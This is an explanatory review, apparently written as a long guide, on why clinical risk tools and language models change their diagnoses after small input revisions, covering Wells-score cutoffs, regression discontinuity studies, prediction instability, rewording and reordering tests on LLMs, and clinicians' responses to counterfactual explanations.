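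A D-dimer test is a reasonable first step if a negative result would leave the risk of embolism low enough to stop testing. Lucassen and colleagues set the limit at 2%. They put the sensitivity of the laboratory tests used in the Christopher study at 97.8% and the specificity at 56.9%. Among 1,000 patients like ours at 3 points, about 168 would have an embolism, and the test would miss about four of them. It would also be negative in about 473 people without an embolism, so a negative result would leave a risk of 0.8%. At 4.5 points, the starting probability is between 24% and 39%, and a negative result would leave a risk between 1.2% and 2.4%. The patient could therefore fall on either side of the 2% limit at the higher score. This assumes that the test performs equally well at every score, which Lucassen and colleagues doubt.

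With a less sensitive D-dimer test, the decision changes at a lower Wells total. Lucassen and colleagues considered two quick bedside tests for general practitioners, with sensitivities of 85% and 87%. They calculated that, to meet their safety limits, a doctor could rule out embolism with a negative result only if the Wells total was below 2 for one test and 0 for the other. With either test, a general practitioner would have to refer our patient at both 3 and 4.5 points, so crossing the 4-point threshold would not change the decision.

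Emergency departments can also disagree about which cutoff to use. *Effectiveness of Clinical Decision Tools in Predicting Pulmonary Embolism* explains that the three-level version of the Wells score recommends an immediate scan only for a high score (7 or more) and a D-dimer test for everyone else. Under that version, our patient has the D-dimer test first at either heart rate. A doctor who knows this has less reason to think the new label shows something new about the patient.

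### Care on either side of a cut-off

Clinicians could ignore a label and respond to the underlying number. To see whether they do, researchers can use a method called regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above a cut-off with patients just below it. They fit one line to the outcomes of patients below the cut-off and another to those above it, then measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off. Patients just either side of the cut-off should otherwise be almost identical, so a gap suggests that crossing it changed their care.

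Cattaneo and Titiunik (2026), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, illustrate the method with Goulden and colleagues' study of suspected pulmonary embolism, which analysed 156,028 emergency patients who had a D-dimer test. Guidance at the time typically recommended a CT scan for results above 500 nanograms per millilitre. Across the whole sample, patients above this cut-off were about ten years older than those below it, but the age difference was much smaller near the cut-off.

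Goulden and colleagues found no evidence that the dye used in the scan harms the kidneys. Their results can also be used to estimate how closely doctors followed the cut-off. The estimated change in a measure of kidney function was −0.1 units (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 1.1) for crossing the cut-off, and −0.4 (−4.9 to 4.0) among patients who had a scan because they were above it. The second estimate is the first divided by the increase in scanning at the cut-off, so that increase must have been roughly 25 percentage points. For most patients near 500, then, being above or below the cut-off probably didn't determine whether they had a scan.

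Other labels have a stronger effect. Lewicki, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Abnormal Flagging of Prostate Specific Antigen Screening Tests*, studied the PSA blood test for prostate cancer at the University of Michigan. The hospital's system flags a result as abnormal above a limit of 3.5 for men in their fifties and 4.5 for men in their sixties. The men's cancer risk, as estimated by two risk calculators, did not jump at the limit, but their care changed sharply. After adjustment for age and distance from the limit, a flag multiplied the odds of a referral to a urologist by 10 and the odds of an early repeat test by 14.

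Odds ratios of this size can make an effect sound larger than it is. If doctors referred 3% of men just below the limit (an invented figure), multiplying the odds by 10 would mean referring about 24% just above it. Doctors also did not follow the flag automatically, since they referred only 52% of all the men with flagged results. But a jump of this kind is hard to defend on medical grounds. The limit rises with age because PSA normally does, so a man with a PSA of 4.0 is flagged the day before his sixtieth birthday but not the day after, even though his risk of cancer has not fallen.

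*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of this kind for a machine-learning tool. It examined the Epic Deterioration Index, which combines 31 measures from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. On four wards at Stanford Hospital, when a patient's score reached 65, the patient's nurse and physician received an alert asking them to meet, work through a checklist and consider preventive steps. The hospital had chosen 65 based on how well it predicted deterioration, without weighing the benefits of a meeting against its drawbacks.

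The analysis covered about 960 patients whose highest score was within seven points of 65. At the cut-off, the alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients who needed a rapid response team, moved to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest. The 95% confidence interval for this fall ran from 20.1 to 0.8 points, so the true effect could be very small. When the range was widened beyond nine points on either side of 65, the interval included no effect. The same analysis found no clear jump in the period before the hospital switched the alerts on. With the alerts on, deaths showed no clear difference at the cut-off (a fall of 0.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6).

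A patient at 66 and a patient at 64 therefore seem to have received different care, although their predicted risks were almost the same. The label was only part of the reason, because the alert came with a meeting and a checklist. Two of the three outcomes are themselves decisions by clinicians, and a team that has just met at the bedside may see less need to call a rapid response team even if the patient is no better.

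There is also a technical doubt about Gallo and colleagues' use of each patient's highest score, which may come after an alert has already changed the patient's care. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) shows how this can bias the results. A patient might reach 66, get treatment because of the alert, and never reach the 80 that would otherwise have followed. The analysis would then place this patient just above the cut-off, among people who were never going to get sicker, and the alert would look less useful than it was. In one of Hait's constructed examples, a true fall of four percentage points in bad outcomes appears as a rise of one point.

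The opposite error is also possible. If closer monitoring after an alert raises later scores, the alert can look slightly more useful than it was. Gallo and colleagues had anticipated this problem and found little or no delay between a patient's first score of 65 or more and the highest score. Hait does not assess their data, but recommends that such studies also report results using a score from before any alert, such as the first. That would be a useful check on the Stanford result.

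Later work has not yet replaced it. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to hospitals that update their model and cut-off over time. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) reports that mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% in 11 hospitals using the same Epic index. That figure does not come from comparing patients on either side of a cut-off, so other changes in care may explain part of the fall.

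None of this shows how an individual doctor reasons. A jump in referrals could mean that every doctor became somewhat more willing to refer, or that some always follow the flag and others never do. A doctor may believe the flag, fear a lawsuit for ignoring it or simply follow a protocol. The method also compares different patients on either side of the cut-off, and their doctors usually saw one label for each, whereas the doctor in the running case has seen both labels for the same patient. Cattaneo and Titiunik caution that the method may fail if clinicians can influence a score to obtain the treatment they prefer. Repeating the calculation won't change a D-dimer result, but a doctor can recount a pulse until it falls below 100. The method is therefore poorly suited to studying the revisions that cause a flip.

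### Round-number ages

Clinicians may treat a boundary as important even when no tool or laboratory sets it. People tend to give too much weight to the first digit of a number, which is why $1.99 seems noticeably cheaper than $2.00. *Age-Based Left-Digit Bias in the Treatment of Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma* cites research suggesting that physicians are more likely to recommend coronary bypass surgery to patients aged 79 than to similar patients aged 80. Surgical risk does not jump on a patient's eightieth birthday, so the difference would have to come from how doctors, patients or families think about being 80.

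The pattern is not universal. *Left-digit bias in out-hospital cardiac arrest* covers 384,200 cardiac arrests in Japan that family members witnessed, and reports no jump at ages 60, 70, 80 or 90 in how often relatives gave chest compressions or used a defibrillator. But how relatives act in an emergency is weak evidence of how doctors choose an operation.

*Heuristic thinking in the workplace* (Shurtz, 2022) offers a better test. It compares visits to primary care physicians in a large Israeli health organisation just before and just after patients reached an age ending in zero, such as 60. Shurtz found no sign that physicians treated the two groups differently in ordinary visits, where they had clear information about the patient. But when they saw unfamiliar patients who wanted immediate care, they were more likely to order basic tests just after the birthday. If the same holds for a tool's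 labels, which Shurtz did not study, an emergency doctor treating a breathless patient they have never met is more likely to be swayed by a changed label than a family doctor who has known the patient for years.

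## Finding out whether the sensitivity comes from the disease or the model

A tool's answer can change a lot for reasons that make no medical sense, so the doctor who got Wells scores of 4.5 and 3 needs to know why the answer changed. There are three usual causes. The changed input may be important evidence about the disease. The patient may be so close to a cut-off that almost any change would flip the label. Or the model may be responding to something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as the wording of a sentence.

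The likelihood ratio, the factor by which a finding multiplies the odds of a disease, helps identify important inputs. At the sensitivity and specificity given earlier for the Christopher study's D-dimer tests, a positive result multiplies the odds of embolism by about 2.3 and a negative result by about 0.04. Correcting a D-dimer result from positive to negative therefore lowers the odds almost sixtyfold, so a change in the tool's diagnosis would be justified.

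Judging by the frequencies of embolism at 3 and 4.5 points, a fall in pulse from 102 to 98 divides the odds of embolism by between 1.6 and 3.2. That is far too much for a change of four beats a minute, so the pulse cut-off causes the sensitivity in the running case.

The causes can also combine. If a language model assigns almost equal probability to embolism and pneumonia, an irrelevant word may change which one it lists first. The same word would have no visible effect for a patient with obvious pneumonia.

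### Five checks on the tool

| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Run the same input again | Whether the output varies by chance |
| Vary the value in small steps | Whether the answer changes gradually, jumps once at a cut-off or moves erratically |
| Reword the description without changing the facts | Whether the answer depends on phrasing |
| Alter an item that should not matter | Whether the model responds to irrelevant information |
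| Look for values that could not occur together | Whether the revision created an impossible patient |

The rerun should come first, because the other results mean little without it. A points score returns the same total every time, but a language model may not return the same diagnosis. If it lists embolism first in 70% of runs on an identical description (an invented figure), two runs will disagree about whether embolism comes first 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A handful of reruns gives only a rough estimate of this variation. If embolism came first in seven of ten runs with a pulse of 102 and four of ten with a pulse of 98, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in three. Each run should start in a new conversation, because the earlier answer otherwise becomes part of the input.

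To vary the pulse in small steps, the doctor could enter 90, 95, 100, 101, 110 and 150 into the Wells calculator. The totals for this patient would be 3, 3, 3, 4.5, 4.5 and 4.5, and the single jump between 100 and 101 shows where the cut-off is. In a logistic model, the risk would rise smoothly. In a more flexible model, it might rise at 98, fall at 100 and rise again at 102. No disease behaves like that, so the zigzag probably comes from chance patterns in the training data. A single bend in the curve is less suspicious, because in sepsis, for example, both a high and a low temperature can be bad signs.

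It is hard to reword patient data without changing the information in it. Replacing "heart rate 102" with "slightly fast pulse" loses the exact rate, so a changed answer might be reasonable. It is safer to swap "shortness of breath" for "breathlessness" and leave every number alone. A bed number would work as the neutral item, but age and sex usually won't, because many diseases are more common in one group than another.

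Impossible combinations often arise from incomplete corrections. A doctor may change a heart rate from 102 to 98 but leave the word "tachycardic" (having a fast heart rate) in the summary above it. The language model then receives a contradictory record, and any diagnosis it gives is hard to interpret.

Not every clinician can run these checks. Epic's sepsis model, for example, takes its data directly from the record, and nobody should put invented values into a real patient's record. The hospital's technical staff would have to run the checks on a test copy. The checks are also based more on good sense than on proven benefit, since research has mostly tested the models, not clinicians trying to explain why a diagnosis changed.

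### Equally good models with different risks

None of the five checks would reveal that another version of the model with the same overall accuracy would have given this patient a different risk. Every risk model depends on which patients its developers studied. Recruiting a different 500 people from the same hospitals would have produced a slightly different model. Prediction instability is the variation in one patient's predicted risk between equally good versions of a model.

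The statisticians Richard Riley and Gary Collins proposed a way to measure it with the bootstrap, a technique that imitates new samples by reusing the existing one:

1. Draw patients at random from the original data until the new sample is as large as the old one. Each patient goes back into the pool after each draw, so some appear several times and roughly 37% do not appear at all.
2. Build a new model from this sample, repeating every step that produced the original, including the choice of predictors.
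3. Use the new model to predict the risk of each patient in the original data.
4. Repeat the process several hundred times and see how widely the predictions for each patient vary.

The developers can then count how many of these models put the patient on the other side of the cut-off. If nearly all of them give the same label as the original model, the label does not depend much on who happened to be in the study.

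In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that tools should make this uncertainty available alongside the risk. CRASH, a calculator for people with traumatic brain injury, already does this. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. IMPACT, another calculator for the same injury, gives only a single figure.

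They argue that a single risk figure doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it is. If 60% of a patient's plausible risks are below a treatment cut-off and 40% are above it, they suggest that the doctor may need more information before acting. The range of plausible risks also tends to be wider for patients with unusual combinations of characteristics, because the developers had data on few people like them.

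Riley and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers oppose showing intervals and that some patients would not want them. An interval is also easy to misread after a flip. Suppose the revised input lowers the 54-year-old's risk from 59% to 55%. Both figures are well inside the original interval, but the fall may still be meaningful. The same model produced both figures, so if it overestimates this patient's risk before the revision, it will probably overestimate it afterwards too. It would be more useful to know how much the *change* varies across the bootstrap models.

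Training on the same patients can produce different models, because a neural network usually starts with random numbers and then processes the patients in a random order. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured how much these random choices affect predictions. They trained each type of model 100 times on simulated patients and compared its predictions for the same 10,000 test patients. In one condition they drew new training patients each time, and in the other they kept the same training patients and changed only the random choices.

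The table gives the width, in percentage points, of the range that contained the middle 95% of predictions for patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%.

| Model | New sample of 500 each time | New sample of 5,000 each time | Same 500, new random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 26.0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 38.9 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 49.1 | 15.4 | 13.7 |

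Random choices alone could therefore move a patient's predicted risk by more than ten points. The logistic regression in the table did not vary, because fitting it involves no random steps. In these figures, the effect of random choices is only a little over a quarter as large as that of new training data, though Miller and Blume call the two comparable. The usual performance measures would not have revealed any of this, since all three types of model were right about 73% to 74% of the time.

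Miller and Blume also calculated how often two trained versions would give the same patient different labels. If 70 of 100 versions put the patient above the cut-off and 30 put the patient below it, 42% of all possible pairs disagree. These disagreements were concentrated near the cut-off, and a wide range of predictions did not always produce them. In data on deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, the neural networks' predictions varied considerably for the patients at highest risk, but many of these patients stayed above the cut-off because it was about 7%.

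A clinician would not notice this variation by rerunning the tool, because a hospital normally installs one trained version, which gives the same answer each time. It could show up when the supplier retrains the model. If the tool's diagnosis for a patient changes between two visits, the doctor should check whether the software changed as well as the patient's pulse. Readers should not apply the exact figures to hospital systems, because the networks tested were small and more training data sharply reduced the variation.

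### Reworded cases read by physicians and language models

A perturbation test alters an input in a controlled way and records whether the output changes. To know whether a language model is too sensitive to wording, it helps to know how physicians respond to the same rewording. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Sense and Sensitivity*, drawing on 1,954 cases from four collections, including Reddit posts in which people described their symptoms, messages to cancer clinics and medical exam questions.

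GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote the cases in up to four ways. It swapped the patient's gender, removed all signs of gender, made the tone more colourful or made it more uncertain. The researchers excluded cases with sex-specific content from the gender rewrites and applied the tone changes only to the Reddit posts and clinic messages. Most changes were slight. In one colourful version, "my arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" became "my arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze".

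This produced 6,232 scenarios, each with three yes-or-no questions about triage rather than diagnosis: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician in person, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience supplied 7,356 annotations, about three for each of the 2,454 scenarios they covered. Five language models gave 226,191 responses. For each question, the answer chosen by most of the three physicians who read the original version counted as correct.

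On the original cases, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. The colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's score by 10.11 percentage points and that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B by 15.91 points. Physicians' scores also fell by about five points on the same two collections. The Reddit posts allow the fairest comparison, because physicians and models answered questions about all five versions. The table shows average accuracy over the three questions, in per cent.

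| Reader | Original | Gender swapped | Gender removed | Colourful tone | Uncertain tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88.1 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 | 84.5 | 82.8 | 79.8 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.1 | 78.2 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.8 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 73.2 | 57.9 | 55.4 | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 69.5 | 70.3 | 67.7 | 64.2 | 67.9 |

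The physicians scored three to five points lower on every type of rewrite, but much of that drop may not be due to the wording. Different physicians read the original and rewritten versions of each case, and doctors often disagree about whether a patient needs to be seen. The physicians who read the originals also had an advantage, because their own votes determined the correct answer. A new set of readers would probably have scored lower even on identical text. The models had no such advantage, so GPT-4o's ten-point fall and the physicians' five-point fall may understate the difference in their sensitivity.

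Having different physicians read each version prevented them from recognising a case and repeating their earlier answer. But it also means the study cannot show whether the same doctor would change their mind after reading a more emotional version, which would be closer to a doctor revising one input.

A rewrite might also have changed the medical facts by accident. To allow for this, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pairs for which the physicians' majority answer was the same in both versions. On these pairs, physicians' average accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen's by 13.0. The physicians' result is not evidence that their answers are stable, because the researchers selected the pairs for that stability. The models' losses are more informative because the researchers did not select pairs by how the models answered. These losses show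 that some models changed their answers when the majority of physicians did not, though GPT-4o's loss is much smaller than the headline figure.

The physicians' majority answer differed in 9.4% to 26.5% of the pairs with a changed tone, depending on the question and the rewrite, and these pairs were excluded. Some of the differences must be ordinary disagreement between doctors, but some of the rewrites may have changed what a sensible doctor would do, since "really" hurting is arguably worse than hurting.

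The models' fault is easier to see in individual cases. A cancer patient reported a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing, and asked whether this was a side effect of treatment. In the uncertain version, the patient reported "some difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect. Most physicians recommended a visit and a test or referral for both versions, but four of the five models did so only for the original.

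All five models are old by late-2026 standards. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and current models may be steadier or unsteady in other ways. The results are still a reason to run the rewording check, but they don't show how often today's tools would fail it.

### Irrelevant facts and reordered evidence

Irrelevant facts can accumulate in a patient's record. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) tested whether such facts affect estimates of the risk that a psychiatric patient will need hospital care. They created 50 artificial patients with 15 relevant characteristics each, then added up to 50 supposedly irrelevant ones, such as eye colour or a liking for chocolate, five at a time. Four language models scored every version five times under each of four styles of instruction, for a total of 44,000 runs.

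The researchers report that irrelevant items made the scores less stable across all models and instructions. By the stricter threshold they set to allow for multiple tests, however, instability clearly grew with the number of added items in only eight of the 16 combinations of model and instruction. Four of these eight used GPT-4o mini, and none used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The researchers also found that the first five items had the largest effect, but some of that effect may be noise. They measured how far each average score was from the patient's original average, in either direction. That distance is zero for the original, but a second set of five runs would differ a little by chance even with nothing added. Scoring the unchanged patients a second time would have shown how much of the first jump was noise. Some of the added items were also not clearly irrelevant, such as exercise and relationship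 status, which a psychiatrist might well want to know.

Some of the models' explanations were still odd. Various responses listed being bilingual or picking up litter as reasons for a lower risk, and having a driving licence as a reason for a higher one. Panda and colleagues caution that these explanations may not reflect how the model reached its score.

A patient's race and sex can be relevant, so they are a less clear-cut test. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added a sentence stating both to 150 medical exam questions and gave them to six models. The answer differed from the original in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. That figure probably exaggerates the effect of race and sex, because the researchers used a setting that lets answers vary from run to run, and the added sentence sometimes created an impossible patient. One question introduced a 45-year-old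 white man and then described a 25-year-old woman. A model may have changed its answer to that question only because the input made no sense.

The order of the facts can matter too. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,050 diagnostic cases from published case reports, with about 26 findings in each. A model received the findings one at a time and, after each, could either wait for more or choose one of ten diagnoses. Three other language models had marked the point at which the evidence was enough to single out the correct diagnosis. Shuffling the findings before this point changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, depending on which of nine models was tested.

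These percentages include more than cases where the same facts led to different diagnoses. A model could answer at any time, so one that answered after five findings had seen a different five in each order. The outcome also counted as changed if the model gave a diagnosis in one order and never answered in the other. But outcomes still often differed when models waited until they had received all the shuffled findings, although the probabilities they assigned to the ten diagnoses were similar. A doctor can avoid some of this problem by giving a model the whole description at once instead of adding findings during a conversation.

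Feng and colleagues also inserted misleading findings into 318 cases. Strongly misleading findings reduced accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than weak ones, and their influence persisted after all the genuine evidence had been presented. This persistence is more worrying than the initial effect, because any careful reasoner might believe a strongly misleading finding at first.

Newer models also changed their answers when the order changed. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, did so in 44.5% of cases. The figure fell to 2.9% when the researchers added software that retrieved reference material and accepted a diagnosis only after a separate check had linked it to quotations from the patient's record. With the same software, the figure fell below 5% for all five models they tried. Testing a model alone may therefore reveal little about a medical product built on it, so a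 hospital should test the product it intends to use.

### Answers that should change but do not

Stability is useful only if the model still responds to important evidence. A useless tool that gave everyone the same answer would pass every rewording test. In the study by Gourabathina and colleagues, MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model, lost no more than 3.62 points under any rewrite, less than any other model. But it scored only 74.2% on the original cases, whereas always giving the most common answer would have scored about 84% to 86%.

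Simple scores are designed to use only a few findings, so they can miss an important change. The Wells score has no item for blood pressure, so a patient's total stays the same even if their blood pressure collapses. The unchanged label should not reassure the doctor in that case.

The fault is harder to spot in language models. Claude Opus 4.8 never gave a diagnosis in 59.8% of Feng and colleagues' cases, even though each case eventually contained enough evidence for one. Among the nine models in their main tests, those that had not yet given a diagnosis when the evidence became sufficient already assigned the correct one an average probability of 70% to 86%. The new evidence had changed the models' internal probabilities, but a user would have seen the same request for more information as before.

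A doctor might look for the decisive evidence by asking the model which finding would change its diagnosis. In a similar test, Deb Purkayastha and colleagues asked each model to make the smallest realistic change to an exam question that would make a particular wrong answer correct, and then to answer the revised question. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. In one success, the question involved the dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, for a patient weighing 50 kg. The model changed the weight to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units.

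In 385 of the failures, the model changed the case and then gave its original answer again. Often the change may have been too weak to justify a new answer, so these failures don't necessarily show that the model ignored new evidence. In a case that pointed to Crohn's disease, GPT-4o mini changed the patient from a man to a woman and correctly kept its answer. Its mistake was to suppose that changing the patient's sex would change the diagnosis. The researchers also chose the target answers without checking that a small change could make them correct, and they used automated judges rather than clinicians to assess the results.

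A model's accuracy on the original questions was a poor predictor of whether it could produce a valid change. A version of DeepSeek answered 81.6% of the questions correctly but produced a valid change in only 10.0% of attempts. MedGemma did best on both measures, with 87.1% and 63.3%, but had the lowest score of the five models in the triage study, so performance on one kind of task is evidently a weak predictor of performance on another.

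It is therefore safer for the doctor to choose the decisive finding than to ask the model for it. In the running case, the doctor could add to a copy of the description that a good-quality CT scan showed no clot in the lung arteries. Embolism should then drop well down the list. If it stays at the top, the doctor has no reason to trust the model just because it gave the same answer at 98 and 102 beats a minute.

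## What clinicians do when shown which changes would alter the diagnosis

A doctor who tests a tool by hand learns only how it responds to the changes the doctor thought to try. Counterfactual explanations automatically find changes that would alter the tool's answer, and what-if displays make it easier to test changes by hand. Studies of these displays are probably the closest published evidence on the doctor with Wells scores of 4.5 and 3, because in both cases a clinician learns how small a change would alter the tool's answer.

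### How a program finds the change

The Wells score is simple enough that a doctor can find the changes that would alter its result by hand. With a pulse of 98 the patient has 3 points, and four single changes would make embolism "likely": a pulse above 100, recent surgery or immobilisation, a previous clot, or signs of a clot in a deep vein. Coughing up blood or cancer alone would bring the total to 4, which is still "unlikely". With a pulse of 102 the total is 4.5, and only two single changes would reverse the label: the pulse falling to 100 or below, or the doctor no longer thinking that embolism is the most likely diagnosis.

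A model with dozens of numerical inputs has too many possible changes to list, so a program looks for the smallest one that crosses the cut-off. If x stands for the patient's recorded values and x′ for an altered version of them, one common approach is to look for the x′ that gives the lowest total distance:

distance = sum over all inputs of |x′ − x| / spread of that input

The prediction for x′ must also fall on the other side of the cut-off. The spread is how much an input typically varies between patients. Dividing by it puts beats per minute and millimoles per litre on a common scale.

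Suppose a sepsis model uses two inputs (all the figures are invented):

log-odds = −6.62 + 0.8 × lactate + 0.05 × heart rate

A patient with a lactate of 2.1 and a heart rate of 102 has log-odds of 0.16, or a probability of 54%. Lowering the lactate by 0.2 or the heart rate by 3.2 beats would bring the patient to the 50% cut-off, and a slightly larger change would bring the patient below it. To decide which change to display, the program divides each one by that variable's spread and picks the smaller result. With a spread of 1 for lactate and 20 for heart rate, the distances are 0.20 and 0.16, so the program displays the heart rate. If the designers use a spread of 2 for lactate, its distance falls to 0.10 and the program displays lactate instead, even though the patient and the model are the same. The displayed change depends on how the designers measure distance, and is not necessarily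 the most important finding.

The nearest change may also be one that no patient could show, so designers restrict the search. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (2023), Lee and Chew let their program alter only the three inputs that contributed most to a prediction, and only within a range taken from patients' normal movements. The program used a genetic algorithm, which scores a set of candidate changes and builds new ones from the best. Brown and colleagues borrowed values from other patients, so each value had occurred in somebody, but the mixture of borrowed and original values may not have. Their program also looked for the fewest changes rather than the smallest, so a short list could contain large changes.

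Which changes are useful depends on what the clinician wants to know. A doctor who suspects measurement error needs to see changes as small as that error, such as a pulse two beats per minute lower. A doctor deciding what to examine next would learn more from a finding nobody has checked for, such as a swollen leg.

Images have no separate readings to change, so a tool has to offer another kind of comparison. Sheng and colleagues describe CheXplain, a prototype for chest X-rays. It shows contrasting images because physicians said they often compare normal and abnormal X-rays when making a decision.

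### Therapists who saw right and wrong outputs

Lee and Chew measured whether counterfactuals changed clinical judgments. They recruited seven therapists, who averaged almost 13 years' experience in stroke rehabilitation, and ten students with no such experience. The participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking. They judged whether each patient completed the movement and whether the patient compensated with other parts of the body, such as by leaning the trunk.

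Participants first gave their own assessment, then saw a neural network's output with an explanation and gave a final assessment. In one condition, the explanation was an attribution chart of the three most influential features. In the other, it was the same kind of chart plus written counterfactuals. For example, one counterfactual was that the output would change from a full to a limited range of motion if two measurements of the shoulder and elbow fell to particular values. Each participant assessed eight cases in each condition, and the network was wrong in five of every eight.

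The table compares the two conditions. "Fewer" means fewer with the counterfactual than with the chart alone.

| | Therapists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs seen in each condition | 35 | 50 |
| Fewer wrong outputs accepted | 11 | 28 |
| Right outputs seen in each condition | 21 | 30 |
| Fewer right outputs accepted | 6 | 4 |
| Net gain in right decisions | 5 of 56 | 24 of 80 |

According to the abstract, counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong outputs by 21%, but that figure is the net gain in correct decisions among all participants (29 of 136). Students accounted for 24 of the 29. The therapists' gain of 5 in 56 was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

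The therapists seem to have become more sceptical in general, but not much better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Their acceptance fell by 31 percentage points for wrong outputs (11 of 35) and by 29 points for right ones (6 of 21). The students were more selective, as their acceptance fell by 56 points for wrong outputs and 13 points for right ones.

General scepticism helps only when a tool is often wrong. Suppose the therapists' figures applied to a tool that was right 90% of the time. In 100 decisions, the counterfactual would lead them to reject about three more of the ten wrong outputs but about 26 more of the 90 right ones. The gains would match the losses only if the tool was wrong about 48% of the time. Therapists would probably trust a tool more if it was usually right, so the real loss might be much smaller. But Lee and Chew had selected the cases to include many errors,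 and their network performed far better on the full set of videos.

Counterfactuals also did not fully protect the therapists from wrong outputs. Lee and Chew measured performance with the F1-score, which runs from 0 to 100 here and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. After seeing wrong outputs, the therapists scored lower than they had on their own, by 8.6 points when they were given only the chart and by 2.8 points when they were also given the counterfactual.

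The reason for the improvement is uncertain. Therapists took an average of 70 seconds per decision with counterfactuals and 49 seconds without them, so they may have done better because they spent longer on each case. A third condition with an equally long text on something else would have helped to separate the effect of the counterfactuals from the effect of the extra time.

Format also complicates Lee and Chew's comparison, because the attributions were shown as a chart and the counterfactuals as text. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) tested two kinds of explanation for QCancer, a tool that predicts cancer risk, with medical students and members of the public. Occlusion-1, one of the two, removes one input at a time and records how far the prediction moves, which resembles revising a single value. Participants reported better understanding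 and more trust with Occlusion-1 than with SHAP, the attribution method that Lee and Chew also used, but this advantage came only from the text version and disappeared when both were charts. Text therefore appears to have raised trust in that study, whereas Lee and Chew's written counterfactuals lowered it.

Therapists and students together rated their trust at an average of 73.78 out of 100 with the chart alone and 45.20 with the counterfactual. Lee and Chew consider the lower figure better calibrated because the network was right in only 37.5% of the cases. However, participants rated how far they could trust the system's scores or analysis, not how often they thought it was right. Because the network was wrong so often, almost anything that lowered trust would have appeared to improve calibration.

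### Nurses and physicians who ranked a patient's warning signs

Brown and colleagues asked their nurses and physicians which findings mattered but did not ask for a diagnosis. Each participant read five artificial cases, which the researchers had made by altering some values in high-risk patients' records to raise the risk further. The researchers told participants that the model had flagged the patient, and participants ranked the five features they thought best indicated the danger. They then saw three explanations in random order and could revise the ranking after each.

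Besides an attribution and a counterfactual, the clinicians saw a rule-based explanation, which lists conditions that are enough to keep the prediction unchanged. In one example, the patient would probably stay in the high-risk group as long as lactate was above 1.4, breathing rate above 20, heart rate above 92 and supplied oxygen above 21%. If a doctor corrected that patient's heart rate from 102 to 98, all four conditions would still hold, so the label should not change. A doctor who wants to know whether a particular revision matters might find this more useful than a counterfactual, which shows one way to get a different label but doesn't rule out others.

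| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of ranking changes | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Agreement that the explanation increased trust (−2 to +2) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Average number of features or conditions displayed | 5.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Participants made an average of 0.54 changes to their ranking per counterfactual, so they left it unchanged after at least 46% of the counterfactuals. Attributions had more influence, but the comparison favoured them. An attribution lists features by importance, which is what participants had to produce. The attribution displays also included every feature that appeared in the other two explanations for the same patient, so they gave participants more reasons to change something. The study had no correct ranking to compare against, so it can't show whether the changes were improvements.

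The difference in trust was small, at 0.17 points on the five-point scale after Brown and colleagues adjusted for the case, the order of the explanations and participants' characteristics. It was no longer statistically significant when participants rated each type of explanation again at the end. The ratings also can't show whether greater trust was justified, because participants never had to decide whether to reject a false alarm. Every patient was meant to be at high risk, and an expert clinician had checked that the cases looked that way.

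Brown and colleagues recommend attributions as the main explanation, with counterfactuals or rules as a supplement. This fits what their participants liked. But with attributions alone, Lee and Chew's participants both trusted the tool more and accepted more of its wrong outputs. Preference and trust are therefore weak grounds for choosing an explanation meant to help clinicians catch errors. Some clinicians would still want a supplement, since 18 of the 39 wanted several types of explanation together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals.

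### Understanding an explanation and spotting a wrong recommendation

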